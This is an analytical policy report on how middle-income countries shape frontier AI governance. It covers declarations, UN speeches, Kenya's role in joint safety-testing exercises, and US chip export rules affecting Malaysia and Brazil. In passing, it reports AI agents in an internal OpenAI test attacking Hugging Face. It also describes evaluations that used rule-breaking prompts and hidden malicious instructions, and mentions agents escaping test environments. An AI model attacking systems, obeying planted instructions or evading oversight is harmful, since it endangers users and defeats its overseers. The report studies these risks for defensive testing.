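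In other respects the developers went further than leaders had asked in September. They promised to disclose their models' known risks and to install mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a rule about release would not have covered them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

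OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Paris declaration, so it reached step four, adoption by the builders, at least on paper. Middle-income countries can claim little of the credit. The signatories did cite the September call among the efforts they were building on, and they wanted evaluation methods and results to be "accessible to countries across different regions", an idea that may come from the September clause. But no middle-income government signed the declaration, which makes it harder to argue that the idea depended on their presence.

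### What governments said at the UN

Signing a text shows only that a government found it acceptable. Speeches give a better idea of what governments want. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the passages on AI from that September's meetings. Most are a few sentences in long addresses about war, debt and climate, so they show what each government chose to emphasise rather than a worked-out policy.

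Türkiye went furthest towards binding rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that a common legal framework for AI was long overdue and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. Unlike the September call and the Paris declaration, a convention would bind the states that ratified it, but it would take years to enter into force, as the African Union's cybersecurity convention did. If the United States and China did not join, a convention on frontier AI would mostly bind countries that have no frontier AI.

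South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, was more concerned with who makes the rules. He said Africa "must have a stake" in shaping them and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. His president had signed the September call three days earlier, so South Africa evidently sees no conflict between safety rules and a larger African role. Its position had changed since its G20 presidency.

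Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government took seriously the calls to slow down frontier AI. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control access to the technology.

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. His position is consistent with the national discretion clause that South Africa had put in its Cape Town statement. It suggests that India would want to run its own safety tests and would resist an institution that could overrule it, though it doesn't rule out common tests. His remarks may be the closest available explanation of why India did not sign in September.

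In Nigeria's statement, Vice-President Kashim Shettima objected to putting risk first. He conceded that people could use AI to wage war, but he wanted more attention to what it could do for healthcare, education, farming and productivity. Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier. Its government may have changed its mind about the risk, or decided that other countries were already discussing the dangers enough and the benefits too little.

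President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed government control over AI innovation, arguing that it gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and to offer tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. The governments that signed in Paris, by contrast, recognised a need for laws that clarify who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. If an agent run from Buenos Aires emptied bank accounts in Nairobi, Milei's limit on liability could leave the Kenyan victims with little to claim.

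A government's income group or region doesn't help much in predicting its position. Nigeria and Kenya are both lower-middle-income African countries, but their leaders said or signed quite different things in the same week. How a country sees its own technological future doesn't help either. Cai and Guan group India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates as countries that seek technological autonomy, but only the Emirates signed at the launch.

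Most of these governments share a concern about access. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, a low-income country, said much the same. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of high-income Barbados, added that every state must have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all.

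Two months later, Barbados hosted a UN Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The Finnish transport and communications ministry said the summit's main message was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, with more attention to sharing the benefits evenly (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). A Finnish minister said that the summit had heeded the September call. Even so, developers could ignore the safety part of the message more easily than the rest. Switzerland will host the next summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

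### Is pacing a form of gatekeeping?

Dar's warning deserves more attention than the other speeches because Dar accepts that frontier AI may be dangerous and still sees a problem with controlling it. Dar argues, roughly, that slowing down frontier AI requires someone to decide which models developers may train or release, and when. Only the American and Chinese governments and a handful of companies can enforce such a decision. They know more about the risks than anyone else, and they benefit if rivals fall behind. On this argument, a minister in Islamabad who hears that a model is too dangerous for Pakistan cannot tell whether this is true.

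After the American directive of June 2026, users everywhere temporarily lost access to two of Anthropic's models. The same month, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described a "very careful, deliberate approach to managing the release of our most advanced models", as The National (2026) reported. He said the purpose was to keep America's friends and partners from being attacked. That may well be sincere, but it means that officials in Washington decide who counts as a partner and how long the others wait.

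India and Pakistan also have an older precedent to consider, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Neither India nor Pakistan joined, and India has long objected that the treaty permanently divides the world into countries allowed to have nuclear weapons and those that are not. A safety rule that froze countries' current ranking in AI would invite the same objection.

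The usual reply is that unsafe models harm everyone, including people in countries that build none. A pathogen, for example, would spread across borders to countries such as Pakistan. Poorer countries would probably fare worse in an epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks because they have fewer hospital beds and security engineers. The Hugging Face incident is a small example. OpenAI was testing American models internally, and no foreign government had any say in whether it should run the test, but the target was a platform that programmers in Lagos and Lahore also use. OpenAI disclosed its connection to the attack on 21 July, two days after it had halted the tests.

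This reply is sound but incomplete. It gives Pakistan a good reason to want someone to check frontier models, but no reason to trust whoever checks them now, so Dar could accept all of it and still repeat his warning.

How a rule affects middle-income countries depends on its design. Suppose an international institution requires developers to pause when a model crosses a capability threshold, until independent evaluators have examined it, and that in 2027 only American and Chinese models have crossed it. The pause would, if anything, benefit everyone behind the leaders. Indian developers would gain time to catch up, and Pakistan would lose little apart from a few months' use of a better model.

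But suppose the institution exempts models already on sale. An Indian company reaches the same level in 2029 and has to ask permission to sell what its American competitors have sold for two years. The evaluators come from the competitors' country and don't publish their reasons. This would be gatekeeping in Dar's sense, but diplomats would probably call it "pacing", as they would the rule without the exemption.

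Even without an exemption, the same test can be a greater burden for a latecomer, because a start-up in Bengaluru can't pay for a large safety team out of its revenue as OpenAI can. Many poorer countries also rely on open-weight models. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban them from publishing its weights. The developers who signed in Paris acknowledged the risk that people remove a model's safeguards and the importance of preserving the benefits of open weights, but they did not explain how to address that risk while preserving those benefits.

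Nigeria's objection is weaker than Pakistan's. If Shettima meant that fear of AI might delay useful medical software, that is a fair worry about badly drafted rules. But testing a few of the most capable models before release would not stop a clinic in Kano from using models that are already available. The clinic would lose something only if it needed the newest model and the test took a long time. Milei worries about governments with the power to limit what others create, but he overlooks the considerable power a company has over others when it alone decides whether its model is safe, and Argentine voters can't remove its directors.

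The gatekeeping argument therefore justifies demanding a share in the checking but is a poor reason to oppose it. A middle-income government that took the argument seriously could ask that existing models face the same tests as new ones, that evaluators from several regions take part, and that the institution publish its reasons when it holds a model back. The September call's clause on trusted evaluation is close to the second request, but the call contains nothing about the treatment of latecomers, where India would have the most to lose.

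Some test reports are too dangerous to share with all 193 governments, such as one describing how a model helped testers to culture a pathogen. Someone would have to decide which officials may read such a report, and those left out would have reason to complain of gatekeeping again. Pakistan could reasonably accept this if its own vetted experts were among the readers. At present, as far as outsiders can tell, those experts would learn about the model when everyone else did.

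## Can middle-income countries take part in testing frontier models?

One remedy for gatekeeping is for more countries to take part in testing. Middle-income countries can already test a frontier model once it is on the market, and Kenya has written and marked tests for an international network of government institutes. Testing before release is harder to join because the developer decides who takes part.

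### Four decisions in an evaluation regime

Before a model is released, only its developer can give testers access. The developer may let them send questions and read the answers or, less often, examine the model's internal workings. After release, anyone with an account can question a closed model, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight one. A country without frontier developers can therefore test a model without permission, but only after the decision to release it. Its findings may still lead the developer to fix a flaw, though people will have been using the flawed version by then.

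Writing the tests and deciding what counts as failing them also takes people, and this work depends more on knowledge of the subject than on computing hardware. A detective in Nairobi who investigates mobile-money fraud could probably write better questions about it than an engineer in San Francisco, but someone still has to run those questions on a model.

A government that took no part in a test would get only an edited version of the results. Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding details that could help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons.

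The last step is to act on the test results. The developer can repair the model, delay it or release it anyway. A government can intervene if it has authority over the company, as the American government did with Anthropic in June 2026. Other governments can at most restrict the model within their own borders, if their laws allow it.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and discusses how to make the results useful. For Kenya or India, the first question is whether any of those evaluators will come from their own countries.

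### Kenya's place in the network

Governments share testing work mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only middle-income member and the only African one.

Kenya attended the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. Its envoy, Ambassador Thigo, said the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

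The body was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift from a narrower concern with institutional safety frameworks to rigorous, comparable measurement.

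Politics probably mattered too. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treat the change as part of a trend, and the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The United States may find it easier to stay in a network devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety. For Kenya, the new name makes little difference to the work, but it does suggest that the members see themselves as scientists comparing methods rather than as regulators.

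The network has so far produced three joint tests and some guidance. In February 2026 it published the points members agreed on about automated testing. It then completed its first guide to best practice, announced around a July meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide explains how to choose suitable tests, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what happened. Singapore, Canada and France also published papers on open questions. The French paper would be the most useful to a small institute, since it covers what to do when time, computing power and expertise are short. It recommends first identifying the decision the test will inform, then running light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

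The guidance is public, so Brazilian officials can use it without joining any organization. The Paris declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, names the network as one way to spread methods and results.

### The joint tests

The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. We can learn much more about what a middle-income country can contribute from the two later exercises, which involved Kenya.

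The second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), examined whether safeguards hold in different languages. The institutes took about 700 English prompts from public collections, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. They translated these into nine other languages, in some cases only partly. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models. A third model graded the answers, and then people from the participating institutes graded them too. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

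The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. It had two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity. Some tasks in the fraud and leaks strand were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests in which the agent would come across a hidden malicious instruction, or might reveal private information through carelessness. The tools were simulated so that a failure could not hurt anybody. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

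| | Second exercise: languages | Third exercise: fraud and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | Singapore |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One closed and one open-weight, both unnamed |
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |
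| Size | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks in each language |
| Average share of safe results | 85% for one model, 74% for the other | About 46% for one model, 23% for the other |
| Kenya's part | Graded and analysed the Swahili answers | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and graded in Swahili |

The drop between the two columns suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. But the models and tasks were different, and an agent could also fail a harmless task through incompetence.

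Neither exercise quite tested the frontier. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 had already been released and were free to download. The members also cared more about improving their methods than about judging particular products, so they did not publish which model got which score. A minister in Nairobi could learn from the report that one of the models sometimes gave harmful instructions in Swahili, but not which one.

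### Who ran the models?

Kenya's role grew from one exercise to the next. It supplied ten of the fraud tasks, about an eighth of the total, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. It also contributed to the analysis in the British-led cybersecurity strand.

But Kenya does not seem to have run any models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of all ten members' roles in the three exercises. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, money and model access it needs. In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Four non-leading members contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise,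 and only Kenya among them has no record of running a model.

Income doesn't fully explain Kenya's role. Canada has no record of running models in the exercises either, and its work on Cantonese and Farsi resembled Kenya's on Swahili. Adan and colleagues note that undocumented work may still have happened, and that either country may have chosen its role. Canada, however, has alternatives, such as its bilateral agreement with Britain on AI safety. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists three bilateral agreements of this kind, which are Britain's with the United States, Singapore and Canada, and none includes a middle-income country.

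Running the tests matters because a government may want to repeat them. When a developer updates its model, last year's score is weak evidence of how the new version will behave. Kenya could repeat much of the second exercise because Singapore put the questions and testing software online. For the third, Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the tools it had helped build. They propose that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This seems a modest request for a body set up to share this kind of work.

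Kenya has reached the third of the five steps on evaluation, changing the wording, if a test's content counts as its wording. There is fairly good evidence that the test would have been different without Kenya, since most of the other tasks came from existing public collections and only one other non-lead member contributed new ones. There is less evidence that Kenya has reached the later steps, because no developer had to accept the tests or act on the results.

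### What local testers find

The usual argument for including countries like Kenya is that safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data. The UN's Scientific Panel and earlier research that Adan and colleagues cite both reached that conclusion, but the joint tests only partly support it.

In the second exercise, safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Well-resourced languages such as Mandarin and Japanese also lagged. On privacy, English did worse than other languages. Results were weakest when testers tried to trick a model into breaking its rules, with at least one model giving an acceptable answer only about half the time in Swahili, Japanese and Korean. In Swahili, the two models differed by 31 percentage points in one category, so a user's safety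 depended heavily on which model they used.

The third exercise supports the argument less well. Overall, the two models handled slightly more tasks safely in English, about 40 per cent, than in other languages, but only because of one model's results. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. They also ran each test only once, and with 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

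The results on grading are better evidence for using local testers. Developers can't pay people to read every answer, so they use AI models as graders. In the third exercise, the two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The AI graders were also usually more lenient than people. In the second exercise, they often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Human graders noticed this in Swahili and several other languages.

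Suppose a developer tests an agent on 156 tasks in Swahili, and its automatic grader passes 100 of them. If Swahili speakers would have marked 30 of those as failures, the true score is 70, but the developer couldn't tell that from its own figures and might release the agent in good faith. A local tester who speaks Swahili could catch the grading error, which matters even if the model is no less safe in Swahili than in English.

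But the developer could hire Swahili speakers for this and would not necessarily need a Kenyan government institute. The pilot produced results for Swahili and Yoruba without any documented African role in that part of the analysis. The later exercises covered Telugu, and the third also covered Hindi, but no Indian institute took part.

A contractor marks whatever questions the client sends, but an institute gives its country some say over what is tested. Kenya's officials could decide to include phishing and impersonation, and their tasks were the only ones in the three African language-safety projects studied by Adan and colleagues that began from African risks. An institute also reports to its own government, whereas a contractor has usually signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. Kenya still had little influence over the harm categories and the scoring, because other members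 had set those.

### India's institute, and the countries without one

Indians speak two of the three languages that the AI graders handled worst, and India has more engineers to work on the problem than any other country in the group. In September 2026, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that the government had established an IndiaAI Safety Institute to work on testing, standards and evaluation. Two weeks later, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, was still looking ahead to the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The institute probably exists as a programme but not yet as a fully constituted body.

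Shrivastava said that 13 projects on safe and trusted AI were in place and that more would follow. At the same time, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a country can produce one without a developer's permission. Kenya, with its ten tasks, has gone further than India on benchmarks.

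After the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, Shrivastava also argued that the two governments should not settle safety rules between themselves and that India and other countries should be consulted. India would have a stronger claim to be consulted if it had test results to contribute. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, a 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warned that if the country waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world.

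In July, India was negotiating for access to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful model to find security flaws. According to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), Indian officials wanted access so they could test the country's critical digital infrastructure. They would be using the model to test Indian systems, not testing the model itself. Indian engineers would learn a good deal about its hacking abilities, but they would have no say in its release. India was also negotiating with the American government, even though the model belongs to a private company.

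India has not settled what it would do with a bad test result. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works for the testing company AiEnsured and so has a commercial interest in more testing, told Business Standard that he wanted a regulator able to demand tests and delay an unsafe release. On 8 October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. By early December the ministry had not published it, citing developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

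These institutes have far fewer resources than Britain's. The British government gave the task force that became its institute £100 million in 2023. Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record that it has its own computing power. The contributors to the third exercise are listed in what seem to be national groups, with about a dozen people each from Singapore and Britain and four from Kenya. Four people are enough to grade Swahili answers well, but not to also follow every new release from half a dozen developers.

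South Africa is outside the network but has people who could test frontier models. Two of the seven researchers behind Adan and colleagues' study are at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, and the South African company Lelapa AI has trained and tested its own small language model for African languages. It did so on eight advanced chips, using free credits from Microsoft. All twelve African projects in the study depended on funding or access that would end, which makes it hard to keep testing models as they change. The study found no African evaluator with access to a proprietary model before its release.

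Southeast Asia may have an easier route. Malaysia's regional safety network brings countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines together with Singapore, which already owns the software and has led two joint tests. Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo wanted a permanent institution so that the work would outlast changes of government, according to Digital Watch. If Singapore ran the models and its neighbours wrote and graded tests in their own languages, the region could cover several hundred million people at little cost, but the neighbours would depend on Singapore roughly as Kenya does now.

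### Can they help with the most dangerous risks?

The joint tests in which Kenya graded answers covered crime, privacy and fraud. A sceptic can say that frontier models are a matter for international rules because of other risks. To judge whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and whether an answer would work. They also need secure computers and preferably access to the model before release. Tests of serious hacking ability have the same requirements. A few Swahili speakers with a grading guide cannot provide this expertise, equipment or access.

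Access to sensitive tests is limited, even for members of the network. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Tests on pathogens are even more sensitive. Kenya can download the questions from the second exercise, but putting questions about culturing a pathogen on the same website would be reckless.

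Some middle-income countries have the expertise to help test frontier models. India has plenty of biologists and security engineers but lacks a formally established institute and an agreement with a developer. Kenya has fewer specialists but could still contribute a few. Testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so limited hardware is less of an obstacle.

It would be sensible for British specialists to write the pathogen questions and for vetted Kenyan microbiologists to judge the Swahili answers. The microbiologists could tell whether an answer was both fluent and dangerous, which neither a translator nor most British biologists could do. The joint exercises did not try this, so the idea that local testers would find biological dangers that others miss is still a guess, though the grading results make it a reasonable one.

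The need for such tests may grow. In the second exercise, the models produced more nonsense in Swahili, Telugu and Farsi than in better-resourced languages. Garbled instructions are less dangerous than clear ones, so the models' weakness in these languages may have given some accidental protection. That protection will disappear as models improve, so somebody has to check whether the safeguards improve as quickly.

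Language skills give middle-income countries much less to offer developers in testing for loss of control. If an agent tries to escape from a test environment or hide what it is doing, it probably makes little difference whether the instructions were in English or Hindi. Indian or Brazilian researchers could work on the problem, but they would have to compete on the same terms as everyone else.

### Votes on technical standards

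Standards bodies look like a more equal place to influence testing. At ISO, each country's national organisation has one vote. A draft standard normally needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. African countries make up about a quarter of the countries working on AI standards at ISO, so they could block a draft with a few allies from Asia or Latin America. But they would first need enough experts to read the drafts and agree on what was wrong with them.

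The larger difficulty is that frontier testers take their methods from outside ISO. Developers can change their models several times while an ISO committee discusses one text. The network's guide builds on a document by NIST, the American standards agency, and ten members agreed on the guide without a worldwide vote. If the network's methods later become the basis for an ISO standard, as often happens with established practice, most middle-income countries will first see them after the main choices have been made.

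Middle-income countries could still ask for a standard that requires anyone who uses an AI model as a grader to check it against native speakers in every language being tested, and to publish the rate of disagreement. Kenya has a seat in the network and could propose this there first. Developers would probably object to the cost, but they would find it hard to argue that a grader checked only in English was reliable in Swahili.

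## Do middle-income countries have any say over chips and data centres?

Controls on hardware might prevent someone from training a dangerous model, which tests can only detect. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a government can count or hold at a port. Middle-income countries mine some of the materials for this hardware and host a growing number of data centres, but most of the important decisions about where the chips go are made in the United States.

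### From the mine to the cloud

A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, was probably designed by Nvidia in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it with Dutch machines and Japanese materials, and its memory most likely came from South Korea. The exporter may still have needed an American licence to send it to Malaysia, because the US claims authority over foreign-made goods if certain American technology went into making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest chip rule, confirms that this claim still applies worldwide for advanced chips.

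A data-centre operator in Johor installs the chip alongside thousands of others. The operator may then rent them out by the hour to a company in Shanghai or Jakarta, whose engineers use them remotely.

| Link | Who controls it | Part played by middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Mining countries and, for many metals, Chinese refiners | South Africa and Indonesia are large producers |
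| Chip design | Mostly American companies | Engineers in India work for some of them |
| Manufacture | TSMC and its Dutch, Japanese and Korean suppliers | Malaysia packages and tests chips |
| Export licence | The US Commerce Department | None |
| Data centre | The operator and the host government | Malaysia, Brazil, India and others are hosts |
| Cloud access | The cloud company, under its own government's rules | Mostly customers |

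The strongest point of control is the export licence, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses.

*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African foreign-policy institute SAIIA, argues that "authority follows ownership" and that most of Africa's digital sovereignty is rented. This is too strong for data centres. Malaysia can inspect a foreign company's servers without owning them, just as it can inspect the company's factory.

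### Where the computing power is

No one seems to publish the distribution of AI computing power by income group. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, among the large AI clusters it could identify, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance and China about 15 per cent. That left around a tenth for all other countries combined, including the rich ones in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. Middle-income countries other than China therefore probably had a few per cent, though construction in Malaysia and India may have raised their share since.

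Africa has about 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to SAIIA, and uses most of it to run models rather than train them. Counting data centres makes Africa's position look stronger, because a few racks in Accra count as much as a giant campus in Virginia. Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centres in Africa, nearly 6 per cent of the American total of 4,438.

There is no equally good capacity figure for Latin America. Brazil, its largest economy, has at least 160 data centres, most in the southeast, according to the Brazilian Senate news service's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). That is under 4 per cent of the American number, and few of Brazil's data centres are likely to hold enough chips to train a large model.

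Malaysia is the main exception. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that it has 117 data centres with a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Much of that capacity must still be unbuilt, since Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as "approved" projects.

### The American chip rules

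In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Every other country faced a cap for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although approved companies could exceed it.

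All 18 favoured partners were high-income. India, Brazil, Malaysia and most other middle-income countries were in the middle tier, along with some high-income countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, was in the bottom tier with China.

The rule never fully took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Middle-income countries gained from this, but the result would probably have been the same if Brazil, India and others had said nothing. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips, several rich countries were unhappy with their tier, and Trump had little attachment to Biden's rules.

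The administration promised a replacement but did not produce one for 18 months, and the older restrictions on China remained. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company received them in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that BIS had to remind exporters of this on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. Washington had meanwhile relaxed its policy on some sales to China itself, considering them case by case from January 2026 instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

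The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, has two main parts. One covers renting and requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or the embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

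Under the other part, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all middle-income except Singapore. BIS describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that buyers headquartered in the US are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports, and that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

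BIS (2026) justified the rule as a way to stop foreigners from using remote access to get around existing controls. The rule doesn't address model safety, since Chinese developers need the licence and American ones don't, regardless of how careful they are.

The five governments had no vote on the rule. They can comment on it until 19 January 2027, but so can anyone else.

### What happened in Malaysia

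Malaysia had a lot of investment to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

Malaysia had also tried to cooperate with Washington. Under US pressure, it introduced controls on the movement of American AI chips in 2025. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix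 bought the chips for its own data centres.

That position lasted less than two weeks. BIS released its rule on 16 November, and two days later Johari told data-centre operators to comply, although his government was still asking Washington what the rule required. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies. In response, Johari's ministry had Malaysia's investment agency warn operators not to host or serve any of the seven.

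The damage so far is mostly to confidence. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not pulled out, and that projects relying on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. One anonymous source in Shanghai guessed that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Data centres that serve social media or online shops are at less risk.

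On 1 December Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said he had told President Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila.

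However, Anwar was talking mainly about making chips, and the November rule is mainly about using them, so he may have refused something Washington had not demanded. So far, Malaysia has reached only the first of the five steps, being present, in talks about a rule the United States had already chosen. If BIS changes the text after the comment period, the case that Malaysia had influence may be stronger.

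### Would anyone miss the minerals?

Some African leaders see minerals as a way to bargain. Jahangir and Hendrix report that at the UN in September 2026, Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a similar link and wanted more "beneficiation", which means processing minerals at home before selling them.

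Congo, a low-income country, mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt. It falls outside the middle-income group, but if that share gave it no influence over AI, Indonesia's much smaller share would be unlikely to give Indonesia any. South Africa mines about 70 per cent of the world's platinum and an even larger share of its ruthenium, a related metal.

AI depends on these metals much less than the shares suggest. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, and chips contain only traces. Carmakers can also switch to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt, as many in China have done. Data centres use a lot of hard disks, which contain thin layers of platinum and ruthenium, but they can use solid-state storage for some of their data. Recyclers also recover a lot of platinum from old cars.

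Chinese companies refine most cobalt and own many of Congo's large mines, so a cobalt embargo would hurt them and the world's carmakers long before it affected OpenAI.

Congo has shown that it can influence the price of cobalt. Seeking a higher price, it suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled within the year. When Congo signed a minerals partnership with the United States that December, its main aims were security and investment.

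No mineral exporter without its own frontier developer, including Congo and South Africa, is publicly known to have obtained a condition on how companies test or release frontier AI. The speakers in New York linked minerals and AI but did not threaten to withhold anything.

China's experience with rare earths suggests that leverage over minerals depends heavily on refining them. When Beijing restricted its rare earth exports in 2025, it won concessions from Washington, largely because China did most of the world's refining and buyers couldn't quickly find other suppliers. Lamola's interest in processing therefore makes sense, but refineries take years to build. South Africa would also have more pressing uses for its leverage, such as securing lower tariffs or more jobs, and it could not use the same threat again to influence AI rules.

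### What Brazil asks of data centres

A country that hosts data centres has more direct leverage than a mining country, because the chips are on its territory and run on its electricity. Brazil is a recent example of what a host can ask for.

On 16 September 2026 Brazil's government published a law creating Redata, a special tax regime for data centres. It suspends several federal taxes on equipment for five years. The government expects to forgo about 5.2 billion reais in tax revenue in 2026 and 1 billion in each of the following two years, according to Senado Federal.

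In return, companies must use energy from renewable or low-emission sources, although the Brazilian law firm BMA (2026) thinks the wording leaves room for natural gas. According to Machado Meyer's *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata*, the bill also limited water use to 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour and required companies either to reserve some of their capacity for the domestic market or to invest more in research. The capacity condition resembles the access to computing power that Brazil and South Africa sought at the G20. None of these conditions concerns how many chips a site holds, who rents them, or what models are trained on them.

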